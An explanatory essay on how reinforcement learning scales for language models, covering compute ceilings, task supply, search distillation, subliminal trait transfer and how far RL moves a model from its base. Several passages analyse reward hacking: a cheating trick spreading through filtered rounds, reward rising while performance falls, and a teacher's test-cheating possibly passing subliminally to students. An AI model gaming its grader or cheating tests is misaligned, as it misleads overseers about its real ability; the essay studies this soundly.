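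The ceiling depended on the training recipe. One of the largest gains came from using more precise numbers in the model's final layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. The extra precision helped because the program that generates rollouts and the program that learns from them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these mismatches distort the updates. A different loss function, larger batches and a longer limit on rollouts also raised the ceiling. Several other popular techniques mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices, reversing any one of them made little difference to the ceiling.

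A larger base model raised the ceiling too. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. A company whose RL is approaching its ceiling may therefore gain more from a better base model than from further RL on the old one.

The curve flattens quickly, at least for one model and one set of problems. In one group of runs, B was about 2, so ninefold more compute takes a model from 10% of its eventual gain to 90%. But OpenAI's models kept improving over a 10,000-fold range of compute. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI also changed other things as it scaled up, such as the tasks and the length of the rollouts, though it hasn't said so.

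Later studies differ on the shape of the curve. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They found a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage of size levelled off above 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion model outperformed the 72-billion one at equal compute because it could take more training steps.

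Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the first 200 steps of two runs almost equally well. When they extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. A short run can therefore fail to reveal that gains will level off, and the straight lines in OpenAI's charts don't show that RL will keep improving performance at the same rate.

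### The supply of tasks

RL also needs tasks that can be graded, and these are harder to obtain than text. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that turns code changes on GitHub into tasks. To qualify, a change must make at least one failing test pass without breaking others. The project obtained 21,336 tasks from 450,000 proposed changes, or less than 5%. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a similar number of coding tasks from GitHub (24,667).

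A rough calculation shows how much compute such a collection can use. Dividing the formula for RL compute by the one for pretraining cancels out the size of the model:

RL-to-pretraining ratio ≈ 1.33 × rollout tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a ratio of 1 between RL and pretraining compute would take about 11 trillion rollout tokens. Suppose a developer has 25,000 tasks, makes 16 attempts at each and goes through the set 25 times. At an average of 100,000 tokens per attempt, the total is a trillion tokens and the ratio is 0.09. At a million tokens per attempt, the ratio is 0.9. Longer tasks can therefore use much more compute even if the number of tasks barely grows.

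Tan and colleagues found that repeating mathematics problems up to 25 times did no significant harm if the total amount of training stayed the same, but at 100 repetitions the model began to overfit. According to the *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), the best number of attempts (rollouts) per problem rises with the compute available and then levels off.

The variety of environments and tasks may matter more than either. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a rule for dividing compute when training agents. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in compute goes toward about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many rollouts and a model 1.8 times as large. The experiments used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, so the exact numbers may not apply to the largest models. But if the pattern holds, companies can't scale RL well just by running more rollouts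 in the environments they already have.

Companies are buying RL environments in large numbers, and Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 firms that sell them. A working copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, spending at least several million dollars. That is a small amount compared with overall RL spending, which Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to bring to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Language models can also produce tasks cheaply by planting bugs in working code. Tasks based on professional work are harder to produce, because developers have to hire doctors, lawyers and other specialists to design them and write the marking criteria.

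Poor transfer between subjects adds to the demand for RL compute. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, RL on mathematics barely improved coding and science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. If that is typical, a company will need to train on new tasks for each field it wants to cover, though the time needed to build those tasks will slow the growth in RL compute.

### How better pretraining affects RL

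Pretraining competes with RL for compute, but it also makes RL more effective. Before training Composer 2, Cursor tested this on three copies of a smaller Qwen coding model. Each copy received a different amount of continued pretraining, then the same brief supervised fine-tuning and the same RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that the copies with a lower prediction loss before RL earned higher rewards after it. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of the work, Rush says that better base knowledge reliably produced a better agent. The test covers only three versions of one model, all trained for coding.

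The most direct evidence on how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose chess because small models can play it reasonably well, which makes it practical to vary both stages. They pretrained models on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was correct. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster as RL compute grew.

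For small budgets, it was best to put almost all the compute into pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieved little. The best share for RL rose as the budget grew. For the smallest of the four models compared here, with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% of total compute. A formula fitted across model sizes gave a smaller rise, from about 20% to 28%, which corresponds to RL-to-pretraining ratios of 0.25 to 0.39. These shares maximize success on the first attempt. When the model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, it was often better to put more of the compute into pretraining.

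Shen and colleagues extended their formula only to 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the largest training runs. They found similar effects of pretraining on RL in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but they did not estimate RL's best share of compute for that model. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the trend better than any particular ratio.

A company that follows this evidence would keep returning to pretraining, as some already have. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so each increase in RL raised the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. They say OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems and that Google, Anthropic and xAI also gained from larger pretraining runs. A new base model lowers the ratio only if its pretraining tokens grow faster than its rollout tokens, because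 making the model larger raises the compute for both stages in the same proportion.

### A settled ratio or an unlimited one

A simple calculation shows why the ratio of RL to pretraining compute might settle. Suppose a model's performance improves by *a* for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute and by *b* for every tenfold increase in RL compute. The best split of a fixed budget then has an RL-to-pretraining ratio of *b* ÷ *a*, however large the budget. Ord estimates that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases as pretraining for the same improvement, which gives a ratio of one third. His critic's guess gives a ratio between one half and two thirds. Both are close to the range in the chess experiments, but the evidence is so different that the agreement may be luck.

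The simple model leaves out several reasons the ratio could go higher. Human text may run out before useful RL tasks do, and models may be able to learn some skills only through RL. A company can also keep adding RL to an old base model, as Cursor did with Composer 1.5. If these factors dominate, the ratio could rise without a fixed limit. That would fit the "era of experience" that some researchers forecast, in which AI systems would learn mainly from their own attempts.

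If the ratio of RL to pretraining compute settles near or below one, human text will remain a large part of training, and today's most heavily RL-trained models will be a reasonable guide to later ones. They will be an imperfect guide because, at a constant ratio, the amount of RL still grows in proportion to total compute. If a pretrained disposition weakens as RL updates accumulate, it could disappear even while the ratio stays the same.

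If RL's share of training compute keeps rising, training will move models further from what they learned from human text. An effect of RL too weak to detect in current models could then grow large enough to matter, so tests on current models would give little assurance about later ones.

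## Training models on the results of their own search

RL can shape models that never go through it, because developers train new models on text written by RL-trained models. The usual method is search distillation, in which developers use extra computation to find better answers than a model gives immediately, then train a model to give those answers directly. In this way, one compute-intensive RL run can affect many later models for a small fraction of the compute it originally took.

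### Origins in board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the method for games in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. A neural network, the apprentice, immediately proposes a move for a given position. The expert is a slower search that finds a stronger move by playing out many possible continuations, favoring moves the apprentice rates highly. The apprentice then trains to imitate the expert. A better apprentice guides the search better, which makes the next expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

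They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The search ran 10,000 simulations for each position, and the network learned from how the search had divided them among the possible moves:

loss = −Σ (n(a) ÷ n) × log p(a)

Here n(a) is the number of simulations that tried move a, n is the total, and p(a) is the probability the network gives that move. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the target is the share of simulations that tried each move instead of the next word a human author wrote. After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, without doing any search itself.

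Putting the network inside the search improved the search as well. The combination won 97% of games against the plain search, although running the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, works the same way, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains. Its network learns to predict the moves that its tree search prefers and the winner of each game it plays against itself. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in all three games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it had no human habits to keep or lose, whereas a language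 model starts the same loop after training on human text.

### The version for language models

With language models, the loop usually looks like this:

1. Sample many attempts at each task from the current model.
2. Score the attempts and discard those that fail.
3. Clean the remaining attempts, for example by removing mixed languages.
4. Fine-tune a model on them.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model.

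The search is often just repeated sampling. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will find a solution in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. Training on those solutions can make the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt.

*STaR* (2022) describes an early version of this training. The model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the right answer and asked it to justify that answer. They fine-tuned the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeated the process. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that this requires questions with known answers, but people don't have to write the reasoning. The method in *Beyond Human Data* (2023)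 samples several solutions per problem, where STaR took one, and it produced larger gains in larger models. The model needs some ability to begin with. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not start improving this way even on arithmetic.

DeepSeek also tried a tree search modeled on AlphaZero's, which *DeepSeek-R1* lists among the company's unsuccessful attempts. The team split answers into steps and trained a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was. But text allows far more continuations than chess does, and limiting the branches could leave the search stuck on mediocre answers. It was also hard to train the second model well enough to guide the search. Long chains of thought allow some of the same searching within a single attempt, because the model can notice a mistake, go back and try something else.

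### From R1-Zero to R1 and other models

DeepSeek went through the loop twice while building R1. It first sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand of these examples and applied RL.

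It next collected about 600,000 correct reasoning traces (written-out chains of thought with their answers) from the resulting model. It added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation, many from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. It then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the whole set. The table gives accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, after each stage.

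| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on the first, small set of cleaned traces | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | RL on Dev1 | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | RL on Dev3 | 79.8% |

Dev3 had received no RL updates, yet it scored slightly higher than Dev2, the RL-trained model that had written its reasoning examples. The base model had therefore learned the skill from the text alone. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the formula for pretraining compute, this took less than 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain V3.

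DeepSeek then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, without RL. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on coding, while the same base model trained on R1's examples scored 72.6% and 57.2%. Distillation spreads solutions that some model has already found. DeepSeek concluded that it is the economical choice for smaller models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

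### Two forecasts

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that much of the point of a model like o1 was to make training data for the next model, since every problem o1 solved could become a training example for o3. A developer could take a long session that reached the right answer, cut the dead ends, and use the clean version to train a better intuition. He argued that the returns from search alone diminish quickly, so it is better to train the model on the results and then search again with the improved model. He predicted that most of the work in big data centers would be search, and that companies would turn the results into smaller, cheaper models for the public. He thought outsiders might never see the intermediate models.

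A skeptic replied that nobody had shown this to work at anything near the scale of pretraining. Other developers had roughly matched o3-mini on benchmarks by training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems, which suggested a one-time improvement that might end when the problems ran out. Gwern himself doubted that the gains would spread far beyond mathematics and code.

By late 2026 the basic prediction looks right for the companies that publish their methods. DeepSeek copied reasoning from its R1 models into V3, and the GLM-5 team took fine-tuning examples from expert models trained with RL. Contrary to what Gwern expected, DeepSeek deliberately kept reflection and checking in its traces. The prediction remains unconfirmed for OpenAI, his main example, because the company has not said what it used o1's output for. If o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model, as Kourabi and Patel report, any such data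 must have been added in later training. Companies have also not stopped offering strong reasoning models to the public. The skeptic's doubt about pretraining scale still stands, since no leading developer appears to have described a model pretrained mainly on such traces.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton make the broader forecast that AI agents will learn "predominantly from experience" and that data from their own interactions will eventually dwarf human data. Their main example is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human-made proofs and generated about 100 million more through RL.

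Silver and Sutton also expect agents to learn continuously over months or years. They expect rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, whereas today people often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. And they expect agents to find more efficient ways to think than human language. They accept that this could make AI systems harder to interpret, but they argue that users' feedback could correct a bad reward function over time. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticized that proposal.

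Experience has grown in importance, though less than this forecast implies. Cursor reports that it used most of the compute for its newest coding model after the original pretraining, and developers now train agents in thousands of software environments. But published training recipes still divide experience into separate attempts, each scored at the end by a test or a grader. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, but they were still human languages. Silver and Sutton gave no date for their forecast, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

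### Imperfect graders, scarce tasks and weak transfer

Both forecasts depend on a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In Go, the rules decide who has won, and in AlphaProof's work a program checks every step of a proof. Most tasks for language models have weaker checks, and their errors do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a fraction p of attempts are sound and all of them pass, while a fraction f of the unsound attempts also pass. The share of sound attempts in the training data is then:

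p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

If f is 5% and half of the model's attempts are sound, about 95% of the retained attempts are sound. On problems where only 2% of attempts are sound, that share falls to 29%, so the training data is least reliable on the problems where the model has the most room to improve.

Checking only the final answer is an especially weak test when the model can guess it. In 16 random guesses at a question with four options, at least one will be right 99% of the time, so a model that can't solve the problem will still almost always produce a chain of reasoning that passes the check. *STaR* names this as a limitation. DeepSeek's RL data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, although science made up only about 10,000 of the 800,000 examples in its later fine-tuning set. The company left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because it could not easily check them. When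 it used a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

The supply of tasks is limited too. DeepSeek's reasoning data for RL contained about 80,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. A developer can sample more solutions to each problem, but the new solutions will increasingly repeat earlier ones.

Gains may also fail to carry over to other kinds of work. R1-Zero followed instructions less reliably than its base model, scoring 46.6% on a standard test where the base model scored 58.6%. The RL that turned Dev1 into Dev2 added 15 points on AIME but lowered the model's score on one of two tests of everyday answers. Scores on those tests improved greatly only after DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness directly. But R1 did better than V3 on questions about the humanities and social sciences, a transfer that surprised DeepSeek.

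### How dispositions pass through the loop

Discarding failed attempts changes how common a trait is only if the trait is related to success. For a trait T, such as double-checking an answer:

P(T | pass) = P(T) × P(pass | T) ÷ P(pass)

If attempts with the trait pass the filter as often as those without it, filtering doesn't change how common the trait is. The new model then copies it from whichever model wrote the traces. A friendly tone in solutions to algebra problems would probably carry over this way.

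Traits that raise the score become more common with every round. Suppose half of all attempts include double-checking, and those attempts pass 60% of the time while the others pass 40% of the time. If the new model reproduces the filtered data exactly and the pass rates stay the same, the share of attempts with double-checking rises to 60% after one round and 88% after five. By the same arithmetic, a cheating trick that appears in 1% of attempts and doubles the chance of passing would appear in more than half after seven rounds.

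Models trained on the results of their own search therefore still inherit from human text, but indirectly. R1's first examples came from R1-Zero, whose habits RL had already changed. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, so DeepSeek deliberately had the examples rewritten in the first person, and R1 says "I" more often. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices. A conversational chain of thought in a model like R1 is therefore poor evidence that RL left a pretrained disposition intact.

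Cleaning may also fail to remove traits that people can't see in the text. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy also came to prefer owls.

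Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how closely a teacher and student must be related for a preference to pass between them. They trained small teacher models to favor an animal, then trained students on filtered number sequences that the teachers generated. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of students passed that mark, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The preference can therefore pass without a shared origin, but the effect is much weaker.

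The models that wrote R1's training traces and the model that learned from them have this shared origin, since all of them came from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The Qwen and Llama models had different origins, so they should be less exposed. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise found much weaker transfer between different models. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as DeepSeek's did. Rewriting the text may not help much, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing.

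Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and is trained towards the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The student still picked up the teacher's preference, even though they had screened the text for words related to the animal. Reusing a few hundred different texts had about 90% of the effect of using 20,000. The last step of GLM-5's training was broadly similar, with earlier checkpoints as teachers, so it may have passed on more than the skills it was meant to restore.

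*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that imitating the teacher's output shifts the student's activity the same way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they updated every parameter of a small model.

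It is unclear how far these results apply to values. Most of the experiments use artificial preferences for animals or colors, and the student may not be learning an attitude at all. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), it made little difference whether the teacher loved or hated cats, because the student mainly picked up the concept of cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students may also pick up traits related to the teacher's. None of these experiments tested whether a student trained on honest-looking traces picks up a tendency the teacher acquired through RL, such as cheating on tests.

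### RL inside pretraining

When a model is fine-tuned on traces from an RL-trained model, its RL-to-pretraining ratio leaves out the RL that trained the source model. The problem grows if a developer puts such traces into the pretraining data of its next model. Suppose one trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in a new corpus come from an RL-trained model. Training on them takes 5% of the pretraining compute, and all of it counts as pretraining. If the two models are the same size and the developer generated four tokens for every one it kept, generating the traces took more compute than training on them (8 operations per parameter for each retained token, against 6). The new model's ratio includes neither that compute nor the older model's RL.

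Counting all those tokens as RL would overstate RL's share, because the traces still contain much that the older model learned from human text. Some model-written text also enters pretraining data by accident. DeepSeek says it put no synthetic data into V3's pretraining, but it found many answers written by OpenAI's models on the web pages it collected.

Researchers have also begun to run RL before pretraining is complete. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and started separate RL runs from checkpoints along the way. From the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by RL on these problems. On competition problems, RL alone helped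 at every stage but never matched fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Before 10 billion tokens, the results depended heavily on chance. Two runs that differed only in their random seed could earn almost the same reward in training, yet only one would improve on new problems. The 18% figure comes from the best of four seeds.

These runs branched off from pretraining and did not feed back into it. Other groups have applied RL objectives to ordinary pretraining text, usually starting from a model already trained to predict such text. If developers mix the two kinds of training from an early stage, they will have no pre-RL base model to use as a clear reference point for measuring what RL changed.

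## How far reinforcement learning moves a model from its base

If a developer keeps a copy of the base model, researchers can measure how far RL has moved the finished model from it. They can compare the two models' weights or the probabilities each gives to the same outputs. These measures can give different results, because a small change in the weights may change the outputs a great deal.

### With a penalty on distance

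When an RL recipe includes a KL penalty, an idealized version of the training has an exact solution. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the last step of RL from human feedback as a problem of this kind. Training looks for the policy π, meaning the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs, that maximizes:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model's policy. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the trained model produces, and β sets how heavily distance counts against reward. The best policy is:

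π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

The new probability of an output is proportional to its base probability times a factor that grows with its reward, r(y).

Suppose a model can solve a type of problem in two ways. A human-like method has a base probability of 99%. An alien method, one that no person would use, has a base probability of 1% but earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.05, the alien method's odds grow by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and its probability rises to about 7%. At β = 0.01, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and its probability rises to over 99%. If the two methods earn equal rewards, the human-like method keeps its odds of 99 to 1 at any β.

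Some recipes set β far lower than either value. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with β = 0.0001. Taken literally, the formula implies that a reward gap of less than 0.0005 can overcome odds of 99 to 1 at this setting. However, recipes scale rewards and penalties differently, and this run stopped after 90 steps, probably well before it reached the optimum.

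The same work includes a run without the penalty. Its gradient norm, the size of the correction computed at each training step, had reached about 47,000 by the last step, compared with 0.064 in a run that kept the penalty but allowed slightly outdated rollouts. Yet the run without the penalty completed 72.5% of the test tasks, while the other completed 62.1%. Both earned over 94% of the available reward in training, so models with similar training rewards can end up with quite different policies. Each recipe was run only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

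### Without a penalty

The GLM-5 team dropped the KL penalty from its reasoning stage, and several of the experiments below also omit it. Without that penalty, the objective doesn't penalize distance from the base model. The base still matters because training starts there and moves away one update at a time.

An idealized natural policy gradient is the simplest case to calculate. This form of RL measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies every option's probability by the exponential of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The log-odds between two methods therefore shift by the reward gap at every step. In the example, the human-like method starts with a lead of log 99, or about 4.6, and loses 0.1 per step. The lead is gone after 46 steps, and after 92 the alien method is favored 99 to 1.

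After t steps without a penalty, the policy is the same as the best policy under a penalty with β = 1 ÷ t. Twenty steps match β = 0.05, and a hundred match β = 0.01. Stopping early therefore limits how far the policy moves from the base much as a penalty does, and continuing without a penalty has the same effect as steadily lowering β.

Ordinary gradient methods change rare behaviors more slowly, since a method that a model seldom uses has little effect on the average reward. If the model has one adjustable score for each method, ordinary gradient ascent with the same step size takes about 540 steps to bring the two methods level. Both calculations also use the exact average reward of each method. In practice, training has to estimate these averages from sampled rollouts, and a method with a base probability of 0.01 appears in only about 28% of groups of 32 rollouts. If its base probability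 were one in a billion, it would catch up after 207 steps in the ideal calculation, but a run of 5.3 million rollouts, like R1-Zero's, would almost certainly never produce it.

In this model, whether the human-like method survives depends on the reward gap between it and the alien method, and on the amount of updating. Compute matters only insofar as it changes these two factors. Making rollouts ten times longer, for example, uses at least ten times as much compute for the same number of updates. If the two methods score equally well, even a very large amount of RL does not systematically favor the alien one.

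### Shared weights

Behaviors in a neural network share weights, so an update that makes one more likely can also change others that were never rewarded or penalized. The example leaves this out because it treats each behavior as separate. Marks and colleagues mention models that were fine-tuned on examples to use archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states. RL is a different training method, but it also changes these shared weights.

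Equal rewards therefore don't guarantee that the base model's odds will stay the same. Updates that improve algebra might weaken or strengthen a friendly tone, even if it earns the same reward as a cold one. The formula can't predict which, because it doesn't include how the network stores the two traits.

Chance can also shift a trait. If the friendly answers in a batch happen to succeed more often, training reinforces friendliness along with whatever caused the successes. Over many batches these chance effects should roughly cancel out, though some drift can remain.

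Reinforcement learning can change a model in ways its developers did not plan. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model starting to write long chains of thought in code comments, or to stop using any tool except the terminal. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team occasionally added new rewards in response, even though training already included a KL penalty.

### How much a rollout can teach

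In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that RL may give a model a million times less information per unit of compute than pretraining does. If so, it is unclear why RL has improved models so much.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL offered far less information than the pretraining of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million rollouts in the RL run, which at one bit each provide at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, and at Ord's figure of 3 bits per token that is about 44 trillion bits, or 8 million times as many. RL used somewhere between 0.2% and 2% as much compute as pretraining, so it offered roughly 17,000 to 170,000 times less information per unit of compute. That gap would remain even if RL used as much compute as pretraining.

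But changing a disposition can take very little information. Concentrating all of a model's probability on a method it used 1% of the time gives a KL divergence from the original model of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Learning to carry out the method takes far more information, but the model already did that in pretraining. RL can therefore change the model's behavior a lot just by making the method more common, without teaching it much.

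*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that most of the information in pretraining is noise for someone who cares only about a task, whereas an RL reward is entirely about success at that task. This could explain why ten steps of RL sometimes produce a clear gain, while ten steps of pretraining almost never do.

As support, the essay claims that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning learns from every token. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment described below, training only on correct attempts did about as well as full RL, as long as the model kept generating new attempts. The essay also concedes that RL provides little information. RL can solve a task only if the base model is already close to solving it, and the essay argues that developers now put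 so much work into mid-training to get the model that close.

Ord's own explanation is that RL improves a narrower range of skills than pretraining does. RL can take a narrow skill very far, as it did with DeepMind's game-playing programs, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for the program to learn another. Pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody was targeting, including fashion advice and knowledge of Ming dynasty politics. Ord expects RL-heavy models to gain less in areas their developers didn't train on. If he is right, RL might leave much of a model's character unchanged because character rarely affects the score. That would hold only to the extent that training other skills doesn't also change character through the weights they share.

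### Changes in the weights

Several groups have counted how many of a model's weights RL changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues compared publicly released models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. The figure for R1-Zero was 86.0%, despite more than 8,000 steps of RL directly on the base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

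These numbers, which suggest that RL changes a model only slightly, depend on how the computer stores the weights. Most developers use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a method designed for this format and found fewer of them. RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

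The lowest RL figure, 36.3%, came from a model trained in ProRL, an Nvidia project that runs RL for much longer than usual. This fits the idea that longer RL changes more weights. But the model is also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that smaller models tend to have a larger share of changed weights. We can't separate the two explanations with only one checkpoint.

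Rounding seems to explain most of the sparsity. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change to a weight is visible in bfloat16 only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight. RL uses small learning rates because large steps make it unstable, so most of its changes fall below this limit. Many training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up until some of the totals cross the limit. The number of unchanged weights after a short run may therefore be a poor guide to the number after a longer one.

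*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested the rounding explanation by running the same RL with 32-bit numbers. The model performed just as well, and the sparsity disappeared.

Other evidence concerns how much room RL needs. LoRA fine-tuning replaces each weight matrix W with:

W′ = W + γBA

Training changes only the thin matrices B and A, and γ is a constant. The rank is the dimension the two matrices share, so at rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. Thinking Machines ran RL on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. Rank-1 LoRA, with about 3 million trainable parameters, performed as well as RL that trained all 8 billion.

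Thinking Machines had expected this because, at one bit per attempt, the run provided at most 320,000 bits of information, and even 3 million parameters were more than enough to hold that. In larger experiments on a Qwen base model, LoRA also produced the same new behaviors as full training, such as backtracking and checking answers. The company predicted that a low-rank LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero's results, but did not test this.

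A small update to the weights can turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, so the number of weights changed is poor evidence of whether pretrained dispositions survive. Marks and colleagues give a better reason to expect continuity: tools for reading a base model's internal concepts usually still work after post-training. But continuity depends on which concepts the model still uses, and counting changed weights cannot show that.

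*Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates in two RL-trained models and found them nearly orthogonal at every layer, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. Updates from supervised fine-tuning were more alike. If this holds generally, there may be no single direction in the weights that corresponds to "more RL", and a side effect in one model might not appear in another. But unrelated weight changes can still produce similar behavior, so the result doesn't rule out shared side effects.

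### Changes in the outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues also carried out the most direct study of how far training moves a model's outputs from those of its base. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with RL that used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested every version on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and coding.

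As the models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but the model lost much more of its earlier ability. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp decline elsewhere.

To find out what predicts this forgetting, the researchers used a task small enough to train to completion, in which a small network learned to recognize whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They measured how much the network lost of an earlier skill, recognizing items of clothing. The best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task, which averages over the base model's outputs instead of the trained model's. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting,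 regardless of the training method. Three measures of change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the same KL divergence explained 71%.

Two further tests support the idea that forgetting depends more on how far training moves a model from its base than on the training method. A network given supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to its existing outputs forgot even less than one trained with RL. A model trained on an RL-trained model's outputs retained as much as one trained with RL directly, so this kind of distillation may preserve a base model's abilities about as well as RL does, at least when both start from the same model.

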